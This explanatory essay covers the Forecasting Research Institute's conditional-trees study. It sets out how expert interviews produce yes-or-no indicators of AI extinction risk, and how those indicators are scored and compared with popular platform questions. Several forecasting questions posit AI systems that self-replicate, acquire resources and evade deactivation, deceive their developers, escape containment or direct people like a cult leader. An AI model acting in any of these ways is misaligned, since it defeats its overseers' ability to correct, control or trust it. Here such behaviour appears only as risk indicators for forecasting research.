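# Forecastable Indicators of Catastrophic AI Risk and the Conditional Trees That Select Them

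## Why forecasters look for earlier signs of an AI catastrophe

A forecastable indicator of catastrophic AI risk is an event, expected well before any catastrophe, whose outcome would change a forecaster's estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Researchers look for such events because nobody can check a forecast of the catastrophe itself in time to use the answer. The main method for finding them is the conditional tree, a diagram that connects nearer events to a distant one through probabilities. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this method on the question of human extinction from AI. In that study, the distant outcome, called the ultimate question, resolves "yes" if the human population falls below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

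Forecasters answer such questions with a probability. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day does not refute the forecast. The service is doing well if rain falls on about seven in ten of the days to which it gave that number. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because extinction can't happen repeatedly, so some readers will doubt that a number means anything here. Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, defended the practice in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom say how large. "High" could mean 2% to one speaker and 40% to another. Stating numbers shows where two people differ, even if both numbers are wrong.

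### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2100

The Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%.

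If AI causes extinction, no one will be left to score the forecasts that predicted it. If it doesn't, forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored until then, and even then survival would be weak evidence about which forecasters were more accurate. FRI compared concerned experts, who have professional experience of AI risk and rate that risk high, with skeptical superforecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, such as a retired engineer who has answered hundreds of questions about elections and oil prices, and whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Since the experts' figure still implies an 83% chance of survival, survival to 2100 would favor the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by a factor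 of only about 1.2.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay skeptical of such forecasts, gives two reasons not to trust forecasters on this risk just because they have done well on other questions. The first is that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction from AI, which has no comparable set of past cases, whereas an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The second is that a track record may not reveal large errors about very unlikely events. If forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, G will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet the essay estimates that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure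 of F scoring better than G. These numbers are so large partly because the essay has F and G forecast different events, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation brings the Brier figure down to around a hundred thousand, which is still far more questions than anyone answers.

Forecasters also learn from their errors, but they never find out whether their forecasts of an AI catastrophe were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats rapid feedback as a prerequisite for learning. It cites earlier work in which forecasters who faced a long wait for feedback made bolder predictions and relied more on their theories.

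It is also hard to reward forecasters for correctly predicting a catastrophe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. The employee cannot expect a bonus for correctly predicting the bankruptcy. Extinction poses the same problem without a remedy, since under any scheme that pays out in 2100, forecasters collect only if humanity survives. Their most profitable report is therefore a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe.

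Milder versions of this problem affect events that people would survive. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a volcanologist who forecasts when a very large eruption will come. If it comes soon, the forecast gets its reward soon; if it does not, the reward may be twenty years off. Anyone who prefers earlier money has a reason to overstate the chance of an early eruption. They work the point out for a best-of-three series in which Alice already leads Bob by one match. Let *p* be the honest probability that Alice wins the series, *a* the probability that she wins it in the very next match, and *r* the extra value that the forecaster puts on being paid one match earlier. Under the Brier score, the report that serves the forecaster best is

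(*p* + *ar*) / (1 + *ar*).

If each match is a coin toss, then *p* is 75% and *a* is 50%. A forecaster who values the earlier payment 20% more does best to report about 77%. The best report equals *p* only if *r* or *a* is zero. On a question about Bob, who can lose early but cannot win early, the forecaster would report too low a probability.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such behavior in tournament data from Metaculus, a public forecasting website where anyone can register and put a probability on, say, the result of the next election. The site combines the answers into a community forecast. The finding matters for indicators too, because a question such as "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. A shorter wait therefore reduces the distortion without removing it.

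Organizers have found partial ways around the problem. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest on long-run threats to humanity, promised prizes for accuracy on its questions about 2024 and 2030 (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock favor reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say and gives feedback within days. They concede that two teams may agree because they share a mistake.

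### What a useful indicator needs

If a distant question cannot be graded, a nearer one might provide some information about its answer. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with climate change. Suppose the ultimate question is whether more than two billion people will die or lose their homes because of climate change by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 will be known by 2041. Knowing it would help forecasters estimate the answer, though it would not settle the question.

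An indicator first has to be something that people can agree to judge "yes" or "no". Two friends who bet on a "hot summer" may disagree about who won unless they decide beforehand that "yes" requires 35°C at a named weather station before the end of August. Forecasters write down such rules and call them resolution criteria. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models) can't be judged until someone defines "major". Karger told Rodriguez that his team spent about six months on definitions for the 2022 tournament, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often those whose bearing on the long run is open to dispute.

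A good indicator also has a real chance of going either way, and its outcome changes the forecast. These two requirements are in tension. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that cost a few lives. The attack would sharply raise anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. They give the skirmishes a 1% to 10% chance, but those would barely change the estimate. Useful questions lie between the two. Their example of whether the Red Sox win the World Series is a clear question that could go either way, but it has no bearing on AI. An event that everyone already expects is not much better, since forecasts already account for it. FRI combines likelihood and effect in a single measure, the value of information, which is roughly how much a forecaster expects to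 learn about the ultimate question from the indicator's outcome.

To find out whether an indicator would change a forecast, researchers ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another does or does not happen. For example, a commuter may give herself a 10% chance of arriving late today, but a 60% chance if the railway cancels her usual train. FRI divides the second figure by the first to get what it calls the relative risk, which here is 6. Medical researchers usually use the term differently, to compare exposed people with unexposed people. FRI compares the conditional forecast with the present forecast, which forecasters make without knowing whether the indicator will occur. The indicator would raise the forecast if the relative risk is above 1 and lower it if the relative risk is below 1.

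An indicator can help predict a catastrophe without causing it, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees for causes, so a high relative risk in their results may mean that an event would make the world more dangerous, or only that it would reveal an existing danger.

Indicators solve only part of the scoring problem. If an indicator has a 2030 deadline, anyone can grade a forecaster's probability for it that year, but the probability of extinction given the indicator will be no easier to grade than before. People can also check whether forecasters then change their minds by as much as they said they would, which McCaslin and colleagues list among the follow-ups they would like to see.

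### How to read a conditional tree

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a town's river will flood this spring. The indicator is whether the snow in the hills will be more than a meter deep on March 1, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be. She would put the chance of a flood at 28% if the snow is that deep and at 4% if it is not.

```
Flood this spring: 10%
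 |
 |-- Deep snow on March 1 (25%) -----> flood: 28%
 |
 |-- No deep snow (75%) -------------> flood: 4%
```

The tree starts from the forecaster's present forecast. Each branch shows the probability of one outcome of the indicator and ends with the forecast she would make after seeing that outcome. In her tree, the relative risk is 2.8 with deep snow and 0.4 without it.

The ends of the branches, weighted by their probabilities, have to average back to the starting forecast. They do:

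0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 7% + 3% = 10%.

In symbols, with *U* for the ultimate outcome and *c* for the indicator:

P(*U*) = P(*c*) × P(*U*|*c*) + P(not *c*) × P(*U*|not *c*).

People easily break this rule of probability. If she had put deep snow at 50% and a flood after deep snow at 30%, the snowy branch alone would have contributed 15 percentage points to the overall chance of a flood, which she had set at 10%. FRI's survey checked for this kind of incoherence and asked respondents to revise incoherent answers.

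Once a forecaster has given P(*U*), P(*c*) and P(*U*|*c*), the same equation gives the forecast if *c* does not occur, so there is no need to ask for it separately. In the flood case, it is (10% − 7%) / 0.75 = 4%. The equation also limits how much a likely indicator can raise a forecast. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and an indicator at 50% cannot consistently put extinction above 2% when the indicator occurs. Nor can a forecaster coherently expect an indicator to raise their forecast on average, so if a "yes" would raise it, a "no" must lower it, if only slightly.

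Karger described a case to Rodriguez that shows how little forecasters may expect their views to change. In a related FRI project, a group of people skeptical of AI risk put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They said they would raise it tenfold, to 1%, if an independent body concluded by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If we treat the group's figures as one person's, the estimate without that finding would be about 0.09%, so the skeptics expected to reach 2030 with their view almost unchanged.

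Larger trees add more indicators in chronological order. The probability of each later indicator depends on the outcomes of the earlier ones. Its importance can depend on them too, as a sudden April thaw matters more to the town after a snowy winter.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute set out to test

Karger runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, whose twenty-year study of forecasting led to the term "superforecasting". The conditional trees study ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and FRI released the report on August 12, 2024. Karger, Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov had sketched the idea in a March 2022 paper on existential risk, where they argued that a tournament could produce accurate probabilities for short-run events and still be of little help if those events were not precursors of anything that mattered.

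In the view of McCaslin and colleagues, earlier research had concentrated on identifying accurate forecasters and improving their accuracy, and had given comparatively little thought to which questions to ask. Experts gave fairly unstructured comments on draft questions for the 2022 tournament, which improved the set but did not show which questions were most informative. Public platforms do not fill this gap, because their users mostly choose what to forecast and tend to pick questions that interest them for their own sake. Some researchers have since begun to measure skill at choosing questions. *CruxBench* (2026), for example, tests how well language models pick out the events that would most shift beliefs about an ultimate question. FRI's study looked at people instead, testing whether an hour of structured interview with someone who knows the field could yield more informative questions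 than those that already attracted the most forecasters.

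## How expert interviews are turned into forecasting questions

The indicators in FRI's study came from interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed each person separately for about an hour. A team at FRI then rewrote the ideas from these interviews as questions that someone could later judge "yes" or "no".

### Whom FRI interviewed

The team wanted people with a mix of views on how likely AI was to cause extinction and how quickly it would advance. It separated high from low risk at a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, and fast from slow progress at 30 years until transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

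FRI recruited the experts by snowball sampling, in which initial contacts suggest further people, who may suggest others. The initial suggestions came from FRI's funders and its own networks. This is a practical way to find people in a small field, but it tends to over-represent people similar to the initial contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and one put it below 1%. The median expert in FRI's 2022 tournament had put the risk at 3%.

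The team added three superforecasters with forecasts under 10% to hear more from the low-risk side. All three had been unusually active in that tournament. The interviewers did not ask directly how soon people expected advanced AI, but those who saw more risk also seemed to expect faster progress, judging from their answers.

Thirteen of the experts had studied or worked on AI risk, for example in technical safety or governance. Most of the others came from related fields such as machine learning and had spoken publicly about the risk.

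McCaslin and colleagues argue that they did not need a representative sample, because they wanted to develop the method and see whether it produced better questions. That is fair for their purpose, but the skew matters more to a reader who takes the questions as a list of what AI experts in general watch for. Someone who puts extinction at 30% may look for quite different evidence than someone who puts it at 0.5%, and the study included few people with estimates that low.

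### The interview, step by step

The interviewer began by briefly explaining conditional trees with a picture. In its published script, FRI warns against using an example close to the subject of the interview, since it might suggest ideas to the interviewee. Interviewees understood what they needed to in about ten minutes. They also learned that they would receive $1,000 if their interview produced one of the project's "highest value" questions. The interviewers did not have time to explain how FRI would measure value, so the prize may have encouraged effort but gave little guidance about which events to choose.

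The interviewer then asked for a starting forecast, the interviewee's probability of extinction from AI by 2100, but did not ask for reasons. Most interviewees had thought at length about the risk but less about an exact number, and many were hesitant to give one. Under the script, the interviewer should say that a rough figure is enough but press for a single number. One interviewee would say only that the probability was between 0.1% and 50%.

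Under the script, interviewers must also refuse a figure that depends on a condition, such as "if we do nothing from now on". A commuter who gives her chance of being late "if the trains run normally" has left out cancellations, so nobody can use her figure to see how much a cancellation would change her estimate.

The interviewer then asked which forces would drive the risk up or down over the coming decades. The answers helped the interviewer follow the expert's reasoning and served as reminders if ideas ran out later.

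The interviewer and interviewee spent most of the hour finding indicators, usually one for each of three dates. The first took 15 to 20 minutes, and each of the others took 10 to 15. For each date, the interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by then and would greatly raise their forecast of extinction. The interviewer read the list back and asked for the best one. Interviewees could join several events with "and" or "or", as long as the result still had a yes-or-no answer. They then added whatever detail they could and gave a new forecast of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer drew the growing tree on a shared screen.

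The interviews usually traced one plausible path along which the signs of danger grow stronger. For 2030, the interviewee FRI calls CQ chose a world in which small groups could obtain the technology to make an extinction-level virus. For 2040, CQ chose robots doing half of all complex physical jobs, and for 2050, a new kind of weapon with huge destructive power. If someone's forecast started very high, or became so after an indicator or two, the interviewer might ask for signs of lower risk instead. That may have happened with the interviewee called MD, who chose unusually good progress in interpretability for 2035 and, for 2040, a disaster that leads the United States and China to cooperate closely on AI safety.

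When an interview produced both a starting forecast and a forecast after an indicator, the second was on average 1.89 times the first, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.3 to 2. An average update would raise a 15% forecast to about 28%. People had within an hour both thought of the events and predicted how much their own forecasts would change in response.

### The 10% floor

Interviewees could only propose events they considered at least 10% likely. This ruled out very unlikely events, such as a nuclear attack on Tokyo. It also limited the size of updates, since an event with a 10% chance can raise a coherent forecast at most tenfold.

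An event met FRI's 10% floor even if it was that likely only given an earlier indicator on the same path. Suppose that each event on a path can happen only after the one before it, and that each just meets the floor. The first then has a 10% chance today, the second 1% and the third 0.1%. In the later rating survey, forecasters judged most questions without assuming that the earlier steps had happened, so a late indicator could look much less likely to them than it had to the person who proposed it.

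The interviewers also did not ask for the probability of each indicator, which McCaslin and colleagues regret. They therefore had to take each interviewee's word that an event met the probability floor. The trees were also incomplete, because nobody could calculate the forecast for the case in which the indicator does not occur. The published script now includes the question.

Even with the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but less dramatic ones, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this. They suggest that a higher floor might work better, partly because people may treat 10% as a target. Experts also sometimes give dangerous events in their own field a higher probability than superforecasters do, so the forecasters who later rate an event may give it less than 10% even if the expert gave it 10%.

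### Why FRI dropped its fixed dates

At first the interviewers asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, to match questions in the 2022 tournament. These dates did not suit people who expected rapid progress. If someone thinks AGI will arrive by 2035 and the danger will come soon afterwards, an event in 2050 is too late to be a warning. Some interviews produced less useful material as a result, so FRI began letting interviewees choose their own dates, with the original three as a suggestion. MD's tree used 2030, 2035 and 2040, and another interviewee, ZZ, used 2027, 2032 and 2037.

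In the first round, most experts stayed close to the suggested dates. Of the 29 indicators, 24 were for 2030 or 2032 and five were for 2026 or 2027. When experts choose different dates, their trees are harder to compare. McCaslin and colleagues recommend common dates where a field broadly agrees on how fast events will move, and individual dates where it does not.

Some of the finished questions changed the dates that interviewees had chosen. For 2037, ZZ suggested that an AI would be directing the actions of tens of thousands of people, as a cult leader might. FRI's final wording allows until 2050. The extra 13 years make a "yes" more likely, but they partly defeat the purpose of letting ZZ choose the date.

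### From a prompt to a question that someone can judge

FRI calls the idea that comes out of an interview a question prompt. FRI left the resolution criteria for later, since few experts have much practice at writing them and the work would have used up the hour. Eight people at FRI shared the writing. For each prompt, one of them drafted several versions from the interview notes, the others commented, and the interviewer made the final decision. The team could then send a summary to the interviewee for comment.

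The writers compared drafts by how much of the original idea each one kept, how concisely it did so, whether anyone could realistically judge the answer, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. For each draft they imagined false positives, where the question would resolve "yes" although the event the expert had in mind had not happened, and false negatives, where the event had happened but the question would resolve "no". For example, if "hot summer" means 35°C at one weather station, a single freak afternoon in a cool summer would be a false positive, and three months at 34°C would be a false negative.

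The writers also changed thresholds or removed conditions so that the answer would not be nearly certain either way. One interviewee proposed that the heads of safety at leading AI organizations would put the chance of extinction at 95% if someone trained an AGI with existing techniques. In the final question, their median answer has to be above 50%. Another prompt concerned AI systems that buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year without human involvement. Automatic reordering at a single large retailer might come close to that already. The final version sets much higher thresholds, including that S&P 500 companies make 10% of their purchases this way on average.

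Some ideas were hard to measure, so the writers left the verdict to people. MD's prompt for 2030 was the arrival of an AI that plans and is strategically aware, as defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question resolves "yes" if Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that FRI's funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from others, relies more heavily on human judgment. Many of its questions would go to a "resolution council", a group that gives its best judgment when no other source can settle a question. This saves a lot of drafting, but forecasters must then predict how the judges will rule as well as what will happen.

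The same list illustrates the problem of mental load with a question about whether the first model trained with ten times the computing power of GPT-4 would send out unauthorized copies of itself. Forecasters could assume a typical scenario for safety work and regulation, which is easier, but each would imagine a different one. Averaging over every scenario would give the forecast a clearer meaning but is harder.

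FRI did not turn every prompt into a finished question. Its count of 75 questions includes 15 that its appendix marks as "not completed", three of them because they were too similar to others.

### One prompt, from draft to final wording

CQ's idea for 2030 is a good one to follow because a partial draft survives from an early survey.

| Stage | Is such a pathogen possible? | Who could make it? |
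|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An extinction-level virus is physically possible. | Small groups can get the technology. |
| Draft | A panel agrees that existing or conceivable technology could create a virus above set levels of contagiousness and deadliness (both left blank), with more than a 1% chance of infecting at least 95% of people. | Many groups outside government could afford it without huge funding, with al-Qaeda before 2001 as a suggested comparison. |
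| Final | At least 60% of a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology agree that creating a pathogen that could threaten human extinction is possible, or probably will be within 70 years. | At least 30% of the same panel agree that producing it would probably cost less than $5 million, in 2023 dollars, within 70 years. |

At every stage, a "yes" requires both parts. Nobody can safely make such a virus to test whether it is possible, so the writers used a panel's opinion instead. In the draft, they tried to define "extinction-level" with figures about the virus's biology. The final wording drops those figures and lets the panel decide what could threaten extinction. Forecasters then have less epidemiology to consider, but experts may interpret the phrase differently.

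The forecasting question replaced "small groups" with a cost limit of $5 million. People can agree more easily on whether something costs less than that than on whether a group resembles al-Qaeda, but money may not be the main obstacle. If the work cost $3 million but only a dozen laboratories in the world had the skill to do it, the answer could be "yes" even though small groups still couldn't do it. The answer could also wrongly be "no" if some experts thought the danger was real but refused to say so for fear of encouraging someone.

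The largest change is to the time frame. CQ had in mind technology that small groups could obtain by 2030. Under the final wording, the panel only has to believe by 2030 that such technology will exist within 70 years, which is a much weaker condition. The change probably made the answer less certain to be "no", but it also made the question about something less alarming. The final text does not mention AI either, so forecasters have to work out for themselves what the answer would imply about extinction from AI. One forecaster who gave the draft a very high value gave the finished question a low one, but that forecaster also had more time to think in the second survey.

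### Delphi surveys and Bayesian networks

Structured methods for collecting expert judgments predate FRI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed one of them, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) describes its aim as exploring whether a hand-picked group of experts agrees. The experts answer anonymously, receive feedback, and answer again over several rounds. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, take the average of the last round as the group's judgment. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected each expert to soon have a console linked to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back.

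In a Delphi panel on the town's river, ten hydrologists might each estimate the chance of a flood, see the spread of answers, and revise their own. FRI's interviewer would instead ask each hydrologist separately what to look for in March that would change their estimate. The interviewees did not see one another's forecasts and had no reason to converge. That suits a search for new questions, because the most useful idea may be one that only one person has. FRI at first asked interviewees to rank each other's indicators, but dropped this because it took too long. The two methods could be combined, with interviews to find the questions and Delphi rounds to estimate the answers. FRI compared its questions only with those on public platforms, so we can't tell from its results whether a Delphi panel would have found better ones.

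A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows. Each event has a table that gives its probability under every combination of the events that point to it. McCaslin and colleagues regard the conditional tree as a simplified version. The simplification saves a great deal of work, as CQ's three indicators show. If each event may affect all the later ones, a full description needs one probability for the first indicator, two for the second (with and without the first) and four for the third. Extinction then needs a forecast for each of the eight possible combinations, so

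1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers.

The interview collected four forecasts, one at the start and one after each indicator. People can learn to do this in a few minutes without any training in statistics, but the method leaves out every other route through the diagram. For example, CQ's path includes no forecast for a world in which robots take over the physical jobs but viruses of that kind remain out of reach. FRI later asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four indicators, but did not ask the experts to do this because it was so laborious.

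### What the method costs

McCaslin and colleagues say a main weakness of the method is that it takes a lot of labor, and the interviews were only a small part of that. FRI tells interviewers to spend up to an hour afterwards completing their notes, and the questions then had to be written and reviewed. Forecasters also had to rate them. FRI allowed 20 minutes per question in its main survey, so rating all 75 would have taken each person 25 hours, and a quick first round was used to cut the set to 13. Experts who had gladly spent an hour proposing indicators were much less keen to rate them.

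The Forecasting Research Institute recommends asking for fewer indicators in each tree and writing up only one or two per interview before collecting forecasts, compared with the study's average of about three. Leaving out the third round would shorten the conversation by only 10 to 15 minutes, so most of the time saved would come from writing up and rating fewer indicators afterwards. The institute would reserve the full process for important subjects with large research budgets.

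It also suggests paying a crowd to propose or filter questions, or having language models do some of that work. Since then, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), at the company FutureSearch, have used AI agents with web access to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and to resolve them several months later. Drafting and judging questions therefore seem to take much less work than they did for FRI. But the FutureSearch team wanted many difficult questions for testing AI forecasters, whereas FRI needed a few whose answers would change someone's mind about extinction.

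## How questions are filtered, tested and joined into a tree

After the interviews, FRI cut its 75 questions to a short list and measured how informative the remaining ones were. It then tested whether they were better than questions already on public forecasting sites, and joined four of its indicators into a tree.

### One minute per question

In the first round, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating the probability that the indicator would occur and the probability of extinction if it did. FRI calculated a rough value of information (VOI) from each forecaster's answers. It then ranked the questions by the group's median VOI, which a single unusual answer barely affects.

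In this round, five FRI staff or collaborators took the place of concerned experts. They had a lot of contact with such experts and tried to judge as the experts would. They picked and ranked ten questions from each of three groups sorted by date, and gave one-minute forecasts only for those.

McCaslin and colleagues wanted FRI's list of questions to be varied, so they filled it by category instead of simply keeping the questions with the highest scores. One category used the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two forecasters' disagreement is expected to change when they learn an indicator's outcome. They passed over near-duplicates and unfinished questions. The list had 13 questions, two of them from Metaculus.

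| Reason for keeping the question | Up to 2030 | 2031 to 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest VOI for superforecasters | Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Developers shut down a power-seeking AI |
| Highest VOI for the stand-ins | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | AI does executives' jobs, or research becomes far more productive |
| Second-highest VOI for the stand-ins | AI arms race with no clear winner | High AI spending, little political attention to safety |
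| Highest VOD | Administrative disempowerment | No AGI that experts trust to be safe |
| Fairly high VOI for both groups | An AI deceives its developers | (none) |
| Random pick from the bottom half | AI buys goods without human involvement | Charity, honest government or democracy declines |
| Popular on Metaculus | An AI passes a long Turing Test | AI matches human intelligence |

The random picks were a check on the filter. If it worked, they should have done badly when people rated them more carefully.

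### How well the filter worked

Both random picks did badly among superforecasters, but among experts the one about AI buying goods ranked second of the seven questions for 2030. The stand-ins' ratings for that date had a strong negative correlation with the experts' later ratings, so the questions the stand-ins preferred tended to be those the experts found less informative. The stand-ins did better on the later questions, where the correlation was positive, at about 0.4.

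Few experts rated each question, so chance may explain part of the mismatch, but it is still a reason for caution about using stand-ins in place of experts. The stand-ins knew the experts' opinions well, but predicting these ratings also required knowing what would change those opinions. McCaslin and colleagues think many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have done better with these experts than the average question they kept.

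The superforecasters' quick answers did not reliably predict their own slower ones either. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.03. In the quick round, every superforecaster's answers gave the question about deep learning revenue a value of zero, and FRI kept it only because the stand-ins liked it. Two months later, it ranked second among the 2030 questions. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but a few very large ratings probably account for most of that, because the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4 among the lower-scoring questions.

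The filter also removed the question that ended up with the highest score. The question was whether, by 2050, AI systems will kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world's response will then do little to prevent a repeat. One forecaster found this very informative in the quick round and most did not, so it had a high mean but presumably a low median. FRI later brought it back, along with a question about AI in the control of nuclear weapons. With only eight forecasters, it is hard to tell whether a single high score reflects an important insight that a median would hide or a rash guess that a mean would exaggerate.

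### The main survey

The same eight superforecasters took the main survey in July 2023. It had 13 questions, with a suggested 20 minutes for each, or more than four hours in total. The forecasters saw the resolution criteria, with links to background information where possible, and received a fixed payment for finishing. They also estimated how the concerned experts would answer.

All eight skeptics had taken part in the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. So they had heard the case for concern at length and still put the risk of extinction at about 1% or less. This probably makes them better judges of the questions than skeptics who had never thought much about AI, but also less typical of skeptics in general.

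FRI recruited 11 experts from the list of candidates for that project. To save them time, it let each expert choose to answer either three or six questions, drawn at random from the 13. So only four to six experts answered each question, compared with seven or eight superforecasters.

The random draw also makes the experts' ratings harder to compare. If one expert reports large updates on almost every question and another rarely updates, a question assigned to the first will look more informative than one assigned to the second. To check for this, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also calculated a score that compares each answer with the same person's other answers. When a reader asked about one of the experts' results, FRI replied that it was wary of reading too much into any particular number from so few people.

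### The comparison with popular questions

Spending an hour of an expert's time and many more hours writing questions is worthwhile only if the resulting questions are better than ones that take less work. FRI collected 265 questions about AI from public platforms, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers. From these it chose ten popular yes-or-no questions that were not directly about extinction.

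FRI measured a question's popularity mainly by how many different people had answered it, because a few enthusiasts can inflate the total number of forecasts by repeatedly revising their own. It also limited the number of questions by well-known writers, whose followers will answer almost anything they post, and chose some questions to cover different topics.

Seven of the superforecasters rated eight of these popular questions in an extra survey, along with the two that FRI had brought back. The other two popular questions had already been in the main survey. FRI then compared all of them by their share of maximum VOI, which is a question's VOI as a percentage of the VOI a perfectly informative indicator would have.

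The highest score among the popular questions was 0.28%, for whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of keeping superintelligent AI under control. A bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor about the Turing Test, in which judges try to tell an AI from people in typed conversation, scored 0.27%. The question with the most traders on Manifold, whether AI could make a good full-length film in 2028, scored 0.00%, meaning these forecasters did not think the answer would change their forecasts of extinction.

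Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. These are the averages, calculated from the scores that McCaslin and colleagues published:

| Date of question | Interview questions | Popular questions | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 1.22% (7 questions) | 0.12% (6 questions) | about 10 | .025 |
| After 2030 | 1.56% (6 questions) | 0.13% (4 questions) | about 12 | .10 |

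FRI describes the interview questions as "nine times more informative" for 2030 and eleven times more for later dates. A ratio of ten to one is strictly nine times *more*, so the figures agree. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of question did not differ. At the usual threshold of .05, only the 2030 result is statistically significant.

### How far to trust the ninefold advantage

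One extreme answer raises the 2030 average a good deal. Administrative disempowerment is FRI's name for AI systems keeping many people from their money, vote, movement, internet access, housing or work. One superforecaster's answers gave it 25% of maximum VOI, while the mean of all eight was 3.55%. Without that answer, the calculation goes as follows:

- The question's average falls to (8 × 3.55% − 25%) / 7, or about 0.5%.
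- The average of the seven interview questions falls from 1.22% to about 0.78%.
- The ratio to the popular questions falls from about 10 to about 6.5.

Removing the extreme answer makes the advantage smaller but the statistical evidence for it slightly stronger. McCaslin and colleagues do not name their test, but a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages and looks for a gap in one direction only, reproduces both of their p-values. Without the extreme answer, the same test gives a p-value of about .013 for 2030, because the interview questions' scores are then less scattered. A two-sided test on the original scores, which allows for either kind of question being better, gives about .05.

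The later questions depend more on a single forecaster's opinion. Leaving out the question about a million deaths, whose score also depends on one forecaster, lowers the ratio from about 12 to 4.6.

The test behind these p-values treats each question's average score as one measurement and does not account for how the averages might change with eight other forecasters. The result gives some reason to think that the two kinds of question would also differ in score if these forecasters rated more of them, but a different group might rate them quite differently.

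The experts rated only two of the popular questions, and they disagreed with the superforecasters about the one on AI matching human intelligence. The experts gave it 4.19% of maximum VOI, more than they gave nine of the 11 interview questions in their survey, while the superforecasters gave it 0.14%. The ninefold advantage therefore reflects what skeptical superforecasters consider informative, and it might have been smaller if experts had rated all the popular questions.

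The comparison was also uneven. Most of the interview questions had already passed the filter, weak as it was, while FRI chose the platform questions for popularity rather than for how likely they were to bear on extinction. One of the 265 platform questions asked whether an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage before 2032. Another asked whether an AI would escape containment by 2029. Neither was among the ten chosen, though both resemble the experts' ideas more than a question about AI films does.

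A fairer test would put all 265 platform questions through the same one-minute filter and compare the best of each set. The study supports the whole procedure of interviewing, writing and filtering over choosing by popularity, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the interviews. The two random picks are the closest we have to unfiltered interview questions. The superforecasters gave them 0.02% and 0.26%, on either side of the average for popular questions, although FRI had drawn them from the bottom half.

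McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms were not trying to maximize VOI and that a deliberate attempt to do so should be expected to do better. The result should still matter to an official who looks to these sites for warning signs, because the number of people answering a question was a poor guide to how informative its answer would be.

### What the experts asked about that the public did not

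The two sets of questions also covered different topics. About a third of the interview questions concerned alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend, compared with 18% of the platform questions. About a third of the interview questions concerned actual harm from AI, compared with 10% on the platforms. Questions about AI's growing abilities and investment in AI made up 72% of the platform questions and 59% of the interview questions. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a question could belong to several categories.

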